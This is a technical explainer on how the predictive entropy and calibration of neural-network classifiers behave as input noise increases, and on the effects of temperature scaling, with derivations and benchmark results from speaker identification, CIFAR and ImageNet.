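# Predictive entropy under increasing input noise, and the effect of temperature scaling

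## Entropy, noise, calibration and temperature

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound clip, to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural-network classifiers usually output a probability for each class, and predictive entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. Entropy is low when one class has almost all the probability and high when many classes share it, so engineers often use it as a measure of the network's uncertainty about the input.

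Denoodt and Oramas (2025), in *Efficient Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing*, trained a network on LibriSpeech, a collection of public-domain audiobook recordings, to identify which of 251 people is speaking in a 1.28-second clip. They then added increasing amounts of hiss to the test clips. Accuracy fell, as it would for a human listener. Entropy rose while the hiss was faint, but at higher levels the network was confident and wrong. When entropy rises as accuracy falls, a user can set the doubtful clips aside or pass them to a person. When it stays low, a user who sees only the output cannot tell that the network has put high probability on the wrong speaker.

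### From logits to entropy

The last layer of a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the class that has it is the network's prediction. Predictive entropy takes in the whole list:

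$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when each of the $K$ classes has probability $1/K$.

Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The corresponding values of −p ln p are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, which add up to an entropy of 0.83 nats. The maximum for three classes is 1.10 nats, so this output has about three quarters of the possible entropy even though it gives two thirds of the probability to one class.

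Entropy usually rises as confidence falls, but predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. At a confidence of 0.5 in the speaker task, the entropy is 0.69 nats if the remaining probability is all on one other speaker, and 3.45 nats if it is spread evenly over the other 250.

The maximum entropy, $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, is 2.30 nats for 10 classes, 3.00 for 20 and 5.53 for 251, which makes entropies from different tasks hard to compare. An entropy of 2.2 nats corresponds to a uniform guess over about nine classes (because $e^{2.2} \approx 9$). This is close to random guessing with 10 classes, but equivalent to ruling out nearly all of them with 251. Dividing by $\ln K$ puts all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps but does not fully solve the problem, because half of the maximum corresponds to about 3 equally likely classes out of 10 but about 16 out of 251. Comparing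 the shapes of curves across tasks is therefore safer than comparing their heights.

### Raising the noise step by step

The hiss makes the test clips differ from the clips in the training set. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, use the term dataset shift for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Covariate shift is the special case in which only the inputs change. Researchers usually file added noise under covariate shift, because the labels stay as they were: a clip of speaker 17 under heavy hiss is still a clip of speaker 17. (The fit is not perfect. Heavy noise also destroys information about who is speaking, so even an ideal classifier would have to spread its probabilities more widely. That is why entropy ought to rise at all.)

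The usual test goes back to Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark that covers images, text and advertising data, and Denoodt and Oramas followed a modified version of it. The experimenter trains a network, freezes it, and takes a labelled test set. At each noise intensity the network classifies a corrupted copy of every test input, and the experimenter records the accuracy and the mean entropy. In the speaker task the corrupted clip is

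$$x_{\text{noisy}} = x + \lambda \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the waveform, $\varepsilon$ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy and mean entropy, plotted against $\lambda$, give two curves to read side by side; the second is the entropy curve. The network and the labels never change, so any movement in the curves comes from the corruption.

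Values of $\lambda$ cannot be compared across datasets, since the same value may hide a quiet recording but barely affect a loud one. Researchers in speech and radio often use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead, which compares signal power with noise power in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, and each 10 dB decrease means ten times as much noise power for the same signal.

Ovadia and colleagues wanted entropy to rise whenever accuracy drops. Entropy need not change under a corruption that leaves accuracy intact. If noise reduces accuracy to chance, which is 0.4% for 251 equally common speakers, entropy should come close to its maximum of 5.53 nats. A flat entropy curve is bad because users get no warning that accuracy has dropped. A curve that rises and then turns down while accuracy keeps falling is arguably worse, since the noisiest inputs then get the same entropy as fairly clean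 ones, and a user who sorts inputs by entropy will trust the noisy ones too.

Mean entropy also hides how entropy varies across inputs. In a task with ten classes, a mean of 1.15 nats can come from a network that has moderate entropy on every input, or from one that has zero entropy on about half of them and maximum entropy on the rest. The second network is much more useful for discarding unreliable predictions, provided that its zero-entropy predictions are correct.

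### Why a rising curve is not enough

Entropy can be computed without labels. *Speech Intelligibility Assessment of Dysarthric Speech by using Goodness of Pronunciation* (2023), a paper on scoring impaired speech, gives this as the reason entropy is often used where labels are expensive. This is also very convenient for deployed systems, where nobody knows the right answers. But because entropy doesn't depend on the labels, it cannot show on its own whether the probabilities are accurate. In the three-class example, it is 0.83 nats whichever class is correct.

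Suppose noise lowers a network's accuracy from 95% to 30% and its mean confidence from 0.97 to 0.80. In most such cases, predictive entropy rises. But confidence now exceeds accuracy by 50 percentage points, compared with 2 on clean inputs, so the rise in entropy is far too small for the loss of accuracy. This is visible only when the entropy curve is compared with accuracy.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. For example, out of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. A network is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty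 Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) stresses that calibration is separate from accuracy, so a network can be accurate but poorly calibrated, or inaccurate but well calibrated.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

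$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If 60 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.40, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.11 may come from overconfidence or underconfidence. The ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

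A more serious problem with ECE is that a useless classifier can score perfectly. If every speaker is equally common, a network that ignores the clip and assigns each of the 251 speakers a probability of 1/251 has a confidence of 1/251 and, on average, the same accuracy. Its ECE is zero, and its entropy is at its maximum for every clip, clean or noisy. Ovadia and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which are proper scoring rules. Under these rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities, so withholding information cannot improve that score.

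NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, $-\ln p_y$. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the output and an ideal answer with 1 on the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)^2$$

Here $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some papers leave out the division by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. For the three-class output above, if the top class is correct, the NLL is 0.41 and the Brier score is 0.06. If the third class is correct, they are 2.41 and 0.44. Lower is better for both. NLL has no upper limit, so a few mistakes that give the correct class a tiny probability can dominate the average. Such mistakes affect the Brier score less, but it responds little to the probabilities of rare events.

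If the correct classes occurred with the probabilities in the output, the average NLL would equal the average entropy. An average NLL well above the average entropy is therefore a sign of overconfidence, though computing the NLL requires labels.

### Averaging several predictions

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often mistake a single network's softmax output for a measure of the model's confidence. Far from its training data, a network may assign a probability close to 1 without justification. They proposed MC dropout as a remedy. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to keep the network from fitting its training examples too closely. MC dropout also does this at test time, running the same input through the network several times and averaging the results. It requires no retraining if the network was already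 trained with dropout.

To build a deep ensemble, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several copies of a network (five by default) on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and average their probabilities. Averaging changes little when the copies agree, but if two copies are each certain of a different class, their average is 0.5 on both, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, although each copy alone has an entropy of zero. The hope is that noise makes the copies disagree. Both methods need several forward passes for each input, and an ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training.

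### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling needs much less computation. It divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example become 1, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities. Guo and colleagues gave the method its modern form by freezing the trained network and choosing the $T$ that minimises NLL on held-out labelled data, which takes a fraction of a second. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to a calibration test that Cox proposed in 1958, and prove that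 for a fixed input a higher temperature means higher entropy.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. Noise breaks that assumption, and a temperature fitted on clean clips does not adjust as the noise increases. Guo and colleagues were also correcting overconfidence, but not all newer networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt, a newer image network, is underconfident on clean photographs. It classified 86.2% of them correctly, with an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. But correcting underconfidence requires a temperature that sharpens the probabilities, which lowers the entropy of noisy inputs as well as clean ones. With EVA, another newer network, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 under the two heaviest levels of corruption.

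The experiments address two questions. The first is whether average entropy rises as inputs get noisier and accuracy falls, or whether the network becomes confident and wrong. The second is how a single fixed temperature affects this relationship, since it can change the entropy but not the predicted class.

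## What a temperature can and cannot change

Temperature scaling leaves the top class the same, and the entropy of each output rises with $T$. These effects follow from the softmax alone, so they hold in every network. How temperature scaling affects the ranking of inputs and the slope of the entropy curve depends on the logits.

### Fitting the temperature

The fitted $T$ minimises the average NLL, also known as the cross-entropy, over $n$ held-out inputs. The algebra is simpler with the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$, which multiplies the logits instead of dividing them. If input $i$ has logits $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{iK}$ and correct class $y_i$, the average is

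$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\right]$$

The second term in the brackets is linear in $\beta$. The first is convex, because its second derivative is the variance of the input's logits, with each class weighted by its tempered probability, and a variance is never negative. $L$ is therefore convex in $\beta$, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. As a function of $T$, the loss need not be convex, but every local minimum is still global.

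Mattei and Loureiro show that the minimum is unique if the network misclassifies at least one held-out input. (The best $\beta$ is positive only if the correct class's logit is also above the mean logit, on average over the held-out set, as it is in any usable network.) Repeatedly halving an interval is enough to find the minimum, and the Python library scikit-learn has the method built in. If the network classifies every held-out input correctly, $L$ keeps falling as $\beta$ grows and the best temperature is zero, which would give practically every later input an entropy of zero. Mattei and Loureiro think the more likely cause of a perfect score is a held-out set that is too small, and they suggest ruling out temperatures below 1 or regularising the fit slightly.

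The first derivative shows on which side of 1 the temperature will fall:

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\bigl(\text{average NLL} - \text{mean entropy}\bigr)$$

If the NLL at $T = 1$ is higher than the mean entropy, the loss falls as $\beta$ decreases, so the fitted $T$ is above 1; if it is lower, the fitted $T$ is below 1. The two are equal at the minimum, so fitting makes the mean entropy on clean data match the NLL on that data, but it does not constrain the entropy on noisy data.

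Suppose there are two classes and the logits differ by 4 on every held-out input. Confidence is then 0.982 and entropy is 0.09 nats. If 90% of the predictions are correct, the NLL is 0.42. The best temperature is 1.82, which lowers confidence to 0.90 and makes entropy and NLL both equal 0.33. If 99% are correct, the NLL is 0.06, and the best temperature is 0.87, which raises confidence to 0.99.

In *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, Dabah and Tirer (2024) fitted temperatures for six image networks, and all were above 1, ranging from 1.05 to 1.72. The two highest belonged to the two most accurate networks, which classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) correctly, so high accuracy does not rule out overconfidence. Minimising ECE instead of NLL gave similar temperatures, from 1.02 to 1.80. By contrast, the underconfident ConvNeXt network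 that Hekler and colleagues studied had a $T$ below 1.

### The top class stays the same

If $z_i > z_j$, then $z_i/T > z_j/T$ for every positive $T$. Exponentiating and dividing by a common sum both preserve this order, so the ranking of the classes within an output is the same at every temperature. Accuracy and top-five accuracy therefore stay the same too. When only the probabilities are available, raising each to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new sum gives the same result as scaling the logits.

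This proof covers a single output. In an ensemble, dividing each network's logits by $T$ before averaging the probabilities can change the predicted class. Suppose one of three networks favours class A by 10 logits and the other two favour class B by 2. The average probability of A is 0.41 at $T = 1$ and 0.56 at $T = 4$, so the prediction changes from B to A. At low temperatures the average is close to a majority vote, while at high temperatures it depends on the sum of the logits. In the experiments of *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), which applied the temperature in this way, the changes in the top class were slight. Scaling the averaged probabilities once, instead of each network's logits, leaves the top class unchanged.

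### Entropy rises with temperature for every input

Let $Z = \sum_k e^{\beta z_k}$, so that the tempered probabilities satisfy $\ln p_k = \beta z_k - \ln Z$. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

$$H = \ln Z - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[z]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the mean of the logits under the tempered probabilities. The derivative of $\ln Z$ with respect to $\beta$ is $\mathbb{E}[z]$, and the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[z]$ is the variance $\text{Var}(z)$ under the same probabilities. Two of the terms cancel, leaving $dH/d\beta = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z)$. Since $\beta = 1/T$, this becomes

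$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

The variance is zero only if all the logits are equal, in which case the entropy is already at its maximum. For any other output, entropy strictly increases with $T$.

The softmax of the logits 4, 2 and 0 has an entropy of 0.09 nats at $T = 0.5$, 0.44 at $T = 1$ and 0.83 at $T = 2$. At $T = 1$ the variance of the logits under the softmax probabilities is 0.63, so raising $T$ by 0.1 should add about 0.06 nats, which matches the actual entropy of 0.50 at $T = 1.1$.

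The entropy of every input rises with $T$, so the mean entropy rises at every noise intensity, and a user who refers inputs above a fixed entropy to a person will refer more of them. The rise is uneven, and it is largest for inputs between a tie and a near-certain prediction. With two classes whose logits differ by $g$, the variance of the logits at $T = 1$, which is the rate at which entropy rises there, is $g^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the confidence. This is 0 for a tie, 0.28 for a gap of 4 and 0.005 for a gap of 10. A tie already has the maximum entropy, and an output with a gap of 10 has almost all its probability on one class, so a slightly higher temperature hardly affects it.

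The same result holds for many other measures of how spread out the probabilities are. One distribution majorises another if its largest probability is at least as large, the sum of its two largest is at least as large, and so on. Mattei and Loureiro point out that, for a fixed input, the output at a lower temperature always majorises the output at a higher one. (The definition in their preprint is worded backwards, but the inequality in the theorem is right.) For the logits 4, 2 and 0, the sums are 0.867, 0.984 and 1 at $T = 1$, and 0.665, 0.910 and 1 at $T = 2$. Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon entropy, therefore rise with $T$, while confidence falls.

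Dabah and Tirer give an elementary proof that scaling with $T > 1$ never increases the sum of the $L$ largest probabilities. Let $p$ be the original probabilities and $q$ the scaled ones. If class $i$ ranks above class $j$, scaling replaces the ratio $p_i/p_j$ with its $T$-th root. The ratio is at least 1, so it shrinks or stays the same, and therefore $p_i q_j \ge q_i p_j$. Let $A$ be the sum of the $L$ largest probabilities before scaling and $A'$ the sum afterwards. Summing the inequalities over every pair with $i$ among the top $L$ classes and $j$ among the rest gives $A(1 - A') \ge A'(1 - A)$, which simplifies to $A \ge A'$.

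Among all distributions with a given entropy, the one produced by temperature scaling is also the closest to the original output by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This result requires a unique top class and no zero probabilities. In an example from Mattei and Loureiro, the probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36 nats. Raising the entropy to 0.90 nats requires a temperature of about 2.7 and changes the probabilities to 0.62, 0.26 and 0.12.

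These guarantees apply to one input at a time. Averaging the tempered probabilities over many inputs gives an estimate of how common each class is, but this average does not have to become more even as $T$ rises. The same is true of an ensemble's average, whose entropy in the three-network example peaks at 0.693 nats near $T = 1.8$ and then dips to 0.686 nats at $T = 5$.

### No other linear rescaling keeps every prediction

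Matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues also tested, is more flexible than temperature scaling because it replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $K$ numbers, both fitted on held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if such a rescaling keeps the top class unchanged for every set of logits, it must be temperature scaling.

Their proof uses ties. When all logits are zero, all classes tie, and they must still tie after rescaling, so the entries of $b$ are all equal. Next, take three classes $i$, $j$ and $k$, and compare logits that are 1 for all three (and 0 elsewhere) with logits that are 1 for $i$ and $k$ only. Classes $i$ and $k$ tie for the top in both cases and must still tie afterwards, which is possible only if the logit of class $j$ adds the same amount to both. Each logit therefore adds one common amount to all the other classes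 and some extra amount to its own. Setting every logit to 1 shows that this extra amount is the same for every class. Since the softmax ignores anything added equally to all classes, only $\beta z$ is left. (The case of two classes needs a separate but shorter argument.)

The theorem concerns all possible logits, so a fitted matrix may still leave the predictions on a particular test set unchanged. But a method that is more flexible than a single temperature and guaranteed to keep every prediction must be nonlinear, such as one that computes a temperature for each input.

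The extra parameters of matrix scaling can also be harmful. In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) studied networks that have classifiers at several depths and stop at the first one whose confidence is high enough. On a dataset with 200 classes, matrix scaling used 40,200 parameters per classifier. It raised the average ECE from 0.13 to 0.19 and reduced accuracy at a quarter of the full computing budget from 48.2% to 37.1%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.02, with an accuracy of 48.9%.

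### Temperature and the entropy of whole sequences

Language models and many speech recognisers produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. Engineers usually apply the temperature to each token's probabilities separately. Applying it to the probability of the whole sequence would require summing over every possible sequence, and there are far too many to do this.

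The entropy of each next-token distribution still rises with $T$ if the preceding text is fixed, but Mattei and Loureiro show that the entropy of the whole sequence can fall as $T$ rises. Their example has two tokens, each 0 or 1. At $T = 1$, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first is 1, and with probability 0.01 if the first is 0. The entropy of the pair is 1.077 nats at $T = 0.1$, falls to 1.053 at $T = 0.5$, and rises to 1.074 at $T = 1$.

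The dip occurs because the temperature also affects which first token is likely. The first token is 1 with probability 0.60 at $T = 0.1$ and 0.52 at $T = 0.5$. The lower temperature makes the first token more predictable, but it also makes the second token a coin toss more often.

Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether this matters in real language models. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) sampled answers to competition mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, at different temperatures. For each answer, it averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities, computed without temperature scaling. On easy and medium questions, this average rose with the sampling temperature, much faster for wrong answers than for correct ones. In the two-token counterexample the average would fall, so the model's typical text does not seem to behave that way.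 However, average entropy per token is not the entropy of the whole sequence, so this result does not settle the question.

### Inputs can change places

A user who checks the most uncertain inputs first needs only the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. With two classes, temperature cannot change this ranking. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-g/T})$, where $g$ is the gap between the two logits, and entropy falls as $g/T$ grows. An input with a larger gap therefore has lower entropy at every temperature.

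With three classes, temperature can change the ranking of inputs by entropy. For example, one input might have logits 0, 0 and −10, and another 0, −3 and −3. At $T = 1$ their entropies are 0.69 and 0.37 nats, so the first input is more uncertain, but at $T = 4$ they are 0.83 and 1.03 nats, so the second is. The first input's probability is split between two classes, and its entropy stays close to $\ln 2$ until the temperature is high enough to give the third class some probability. The second input has one leading class and two less likely classes with equal logits, which both gain probability at much lower temperatures. The order reverses near $T = 1.6$, which is within the range of temperatures that Dabah and Tirer found for real networks. The first input has lower confidence at both $T = 1$ and $T = 4$, so the ranking by confidence does not change.

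Several papers nevertheless state or imply that temperature never reorders inputs. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, writes that temperature scaling "cannot change the order of pixels by uncertainty". The paper detects blood vessels in images of the retina, and each pixel is either vessel or background, so this is true for the entropy of a single output. Maganti ranked the pixels by the disagreement between repeated predictions, which the two-class argument does not cover. But the score for how well this ranking picked out wrong pixels stayed at 0.722 for one method and 0.881 for the other after scaling, with fitted temperatures of 1.20 and 1.35. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* calls scaling "exactly order-preserving" for a single network and treats measures based on rankings as essentially unaffected.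 Scaling does preserve the ranking of classes within an output, but with three or more classes it can change the ranking of inputs. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) states instead that temperature changes how the confidence margin ranks examples.

Changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give an example in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a study of classifiers that answer only when a score such as confidence is high enough. At $T = 1$, an input with logits −2, −3 and −3 has a confidence of 0.576, and an input with logits 0, −0.1 and −3 has a confidence of 0.512. At $T = 3$, the first input's confidence is 0.411 and the second's is 0.428. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be very rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures and, in their view,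 only if the logits are finely tuned.

This argument seems too strong, because two inputs can change places without being tied at the fitted temperature. Their confidences only need to cross once between 1 and $T$, which happens for a whole range of logits.

Their measurements are better evidence for a small effect. They compared the rankings of real classifiers with a perfect ranking, in which every correct prediction comes before every wrong one. In three networks trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE but left the distance from the perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five networks reduced this distance the most. They conclude that temperature scaling can improve a ranking slightly, but that a substantial improvement needs methods that add new information about each input.

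In experiments by Kubaty and colleagues, fitting temperatures changed how inputs were ranked by confidence. Their score measured how well confidence identified the inputs on which the network should stop early, and it depended only on the ranking. Fitting temperatures raised the average score from 0.74 to 0.76 in one network, from 0.82 to 0.83 in another, and from 0.81 to 0.82 in a third. The stopping rule also depended only on rankings, because its thresholds let a fixed share of inputs stop at each classifier. Yet accuracy at a given computing budget changed by between −0.3 and +1.0 percentage points. Neither the scores nor the accuracies would have changed if the temperatures had preserved every ranking.

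Dabah and Tirer's main experiment suggests that temperature scaling may change rankings by entropy more than rankings by confidence. They studied conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. The method scores every class for every input and sets its cut-off using the scores of the correct classes on held-out data, so a temperature that kept all these scores in the same order would leave every set unchanged. When the score of a class used only its own probability, scaling reduced the average set size for one CIFAR-100 network from 1.62 to 1.57 classes. When it used the sum of the probabilities from the top class down to that class, the average grew from 5.31 to 9.14. Like entropy, these sums depend heavily on the many unlikely classes.

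### How a temperature can reverse an entropy curve

Even with two classes, where the ranking of inputs is fixed, a temperature can change which of two groups has the higher mean entropy. The mean depends on the size of the differences between inputs as well as on their order. Suppose every clean input has a logit gap of 4. Noise reduces the gap to 0 for half the inputs and widens it to 10 for the other half. Entropies in nats are:

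| $T$ | Clean, gap 4 | Noisy, gap 0 | Noisy, gap 10 | Noisy, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Noise raises the mean entropy from 0.09 to 0.35 at $T = 1$ but lowers it from 0.58 to 0.48 at $T = 4$. The effect reverses just above $T = 2$. As the temperature rises, ties stay at maximum entropy and the entropy of inputs with a gap of 10 increases little at first, so the mean entropy of the clean inputs rises above that of the noisy inputs.

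A fitted temperature can be high enough for this to happen. The network's confidence on clean inputs is 98%. If its accuracy on them is 88%, the fit gives $T = 2$, and if it is 73%, the fit gives $T = 4$. The entropy curve of a sufficiently overconfident network can therefore rise with noise before temperature scaling and fall with noise after it, although the predictions and the ranking of the inputs stay the same.

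At high temperatures there is a useful approximation for any number of classes:

$$H \approx \ln K - \frac{V}{2T^2}$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the logits, with equal weight on each class. The group with the larger average $V$ has the lower mean entropy once $T$ is high enough. In the example, $V$ is 4 for clean inputs and averages 12.5 for noisy ones. At low temperatures, nearly all the entropy comes from inputs whose top classes are almost tied. Noise that produces both more near-ties and larger logits therefore tends to raise mean entropy at low temperatures and lower it at high ones.

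With three classes, changing the temperature can reverse the direction of an entropy curve even if noise affects every input in the same way. If every clean input has the logits 0, −3 and −3 and every noisy input has 0, 0 and −10, the mean entropy rises with noise from 0.37 to 0.69 at $T = 1$ but falls from 1.03 to 0.83 at $T = 4$.

With two classes, no temperature can reverse the curve if noise shifts the whole distribution of gaps downwards, meaning that for every value $g$, the share of inputs with a gap above $g$ is no larger after the noise than before. If the clean and noisy inputs are each sorted by gap and paired in order, the noisy gap in every pair is no larger than the clean one. Entropy falls as $g/T$ grows, so the noisy input in each pair has at least as much entropy as the clean one at every temperature. Average entropy is therefore at least as high with noise as without it.

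With more classes, a sufficient condition is that noise does not widen the gap between any two adjacent classes in an input's ranking. The probability ratios of higher-ranked to lower-ranked classes then do not increase, and the proof of majorisation applies again. The simplest case is noise that multiplies all the logits by a factor below 1, which is equivalent to raising the temperature.

A temperature can still flatten such a curve almost completely. If noise narrows every two-class gap from 4 to 2, the mean entropy rises by 0.28 nats at $T = 1$, but only by 0.08 at $T = 4$ and by 0.003 at $T = 0.25$. With or without the noise, the entropy is close to its maximum at very high temperatures and close to zero at very low ones.

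The pairing argument also works in the other direction. If noise shifts the whole distribution of gaps upwards, mean entropy falls at every temperature $T$, even as accuracy drops.

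## Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

Only experiments can show whether noise narrows or widens the gaps between a real network's logits. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods, including temperature scaling, on data shifted in steps away from the training set.

Their simplest task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small network on the ordinary digits, then rotated the test digits by increasing angles or shifted them sideways. For photographs, they used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities each. They trained a text classifier on ten of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, and tested it on posts about the other ten. For advertising, they trained a network to predict clicks in the Criteo dataset of 37 million examples, then replaced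 a growing share of the categorical features with random values. In most tasks, they also tested the networks on inputs that belonged to none of the training classes. For example, they tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN.

The baseline was an ordinary network, called "vanilla". The other methods were temperature scaling of the same kind of network on clean held-out data, MC dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The comparison also included versions of dropout and SVI that affect only the last layer, which takes less computation.

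They wanted entropy to rise as accuracy fell. They also hoped that a network that was well calibrated on clean data would stay well calibrated on shifted data, which is a stricter requirement.

### The corrupted photographs

The corruptions came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. This dataset applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities, giving 75 corrupted copies of each photograph. Three are kinds of noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper specks. The others are four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital distortions, including pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C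 and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Researchers are supposed to train on clean images and use the corrupted ones only for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning, including Gaussian blur. Ovadia and colleagues used Gaussian blur for testing, which helps explain why they had 16 kinds of corruption and later papers usually have 15.

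Different corruptions with the same severity number can damage an image by very different amounts. AlexNet, an early image network, misclassified 43.5% of clean ImageNet photographs. Its error, averaged over the five severities, was 56.5% when the brightness changed and 92.3% under impulse noise. An average over all corruptions at severity 5 therefore mixes nearly unrecognisable images with fairly clear ones, and it usually understates the effect of noise.

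### Calibration under corruption

On both sets of photographs, accuracy fell and ECE rose with the intensity of the corruption, whichever method Ovadia and colleagues used. Their appendix gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
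|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling lowered the vanilla network's ECE at every quartile, but by a smaller percentage where calibration was worst. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was 61% at the median and 38% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet it fell from 46% at the lower quartile to 21% at the upper quartile. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling also had a lower ECE than the ensemble, which did better only under stronger shift.

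The Brier scores give a similar ranking on CIFAR-10, with medians of 0.425 for the vanilla network, 0.392 with temperature scaling, 0.349 with dropout and 0.299 for the ensemble. (These scores cannot include the division by $K$, since with ten classes that would cap them at 0.2.) Part of the ensemble's lead comes from its higher accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot improve. On ImageNet, dropout's advantage over temperature scaling depends on the measure, since its ECE was lower but its median Brier score was worse, at 0.754 against 0.726.

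An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, which might have explained its results. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the vanilla and dropout networks, but the larger networks had no better accuracy or calibration under medium and strong shift. Most of the benefit of an ensemble came from its first five members.

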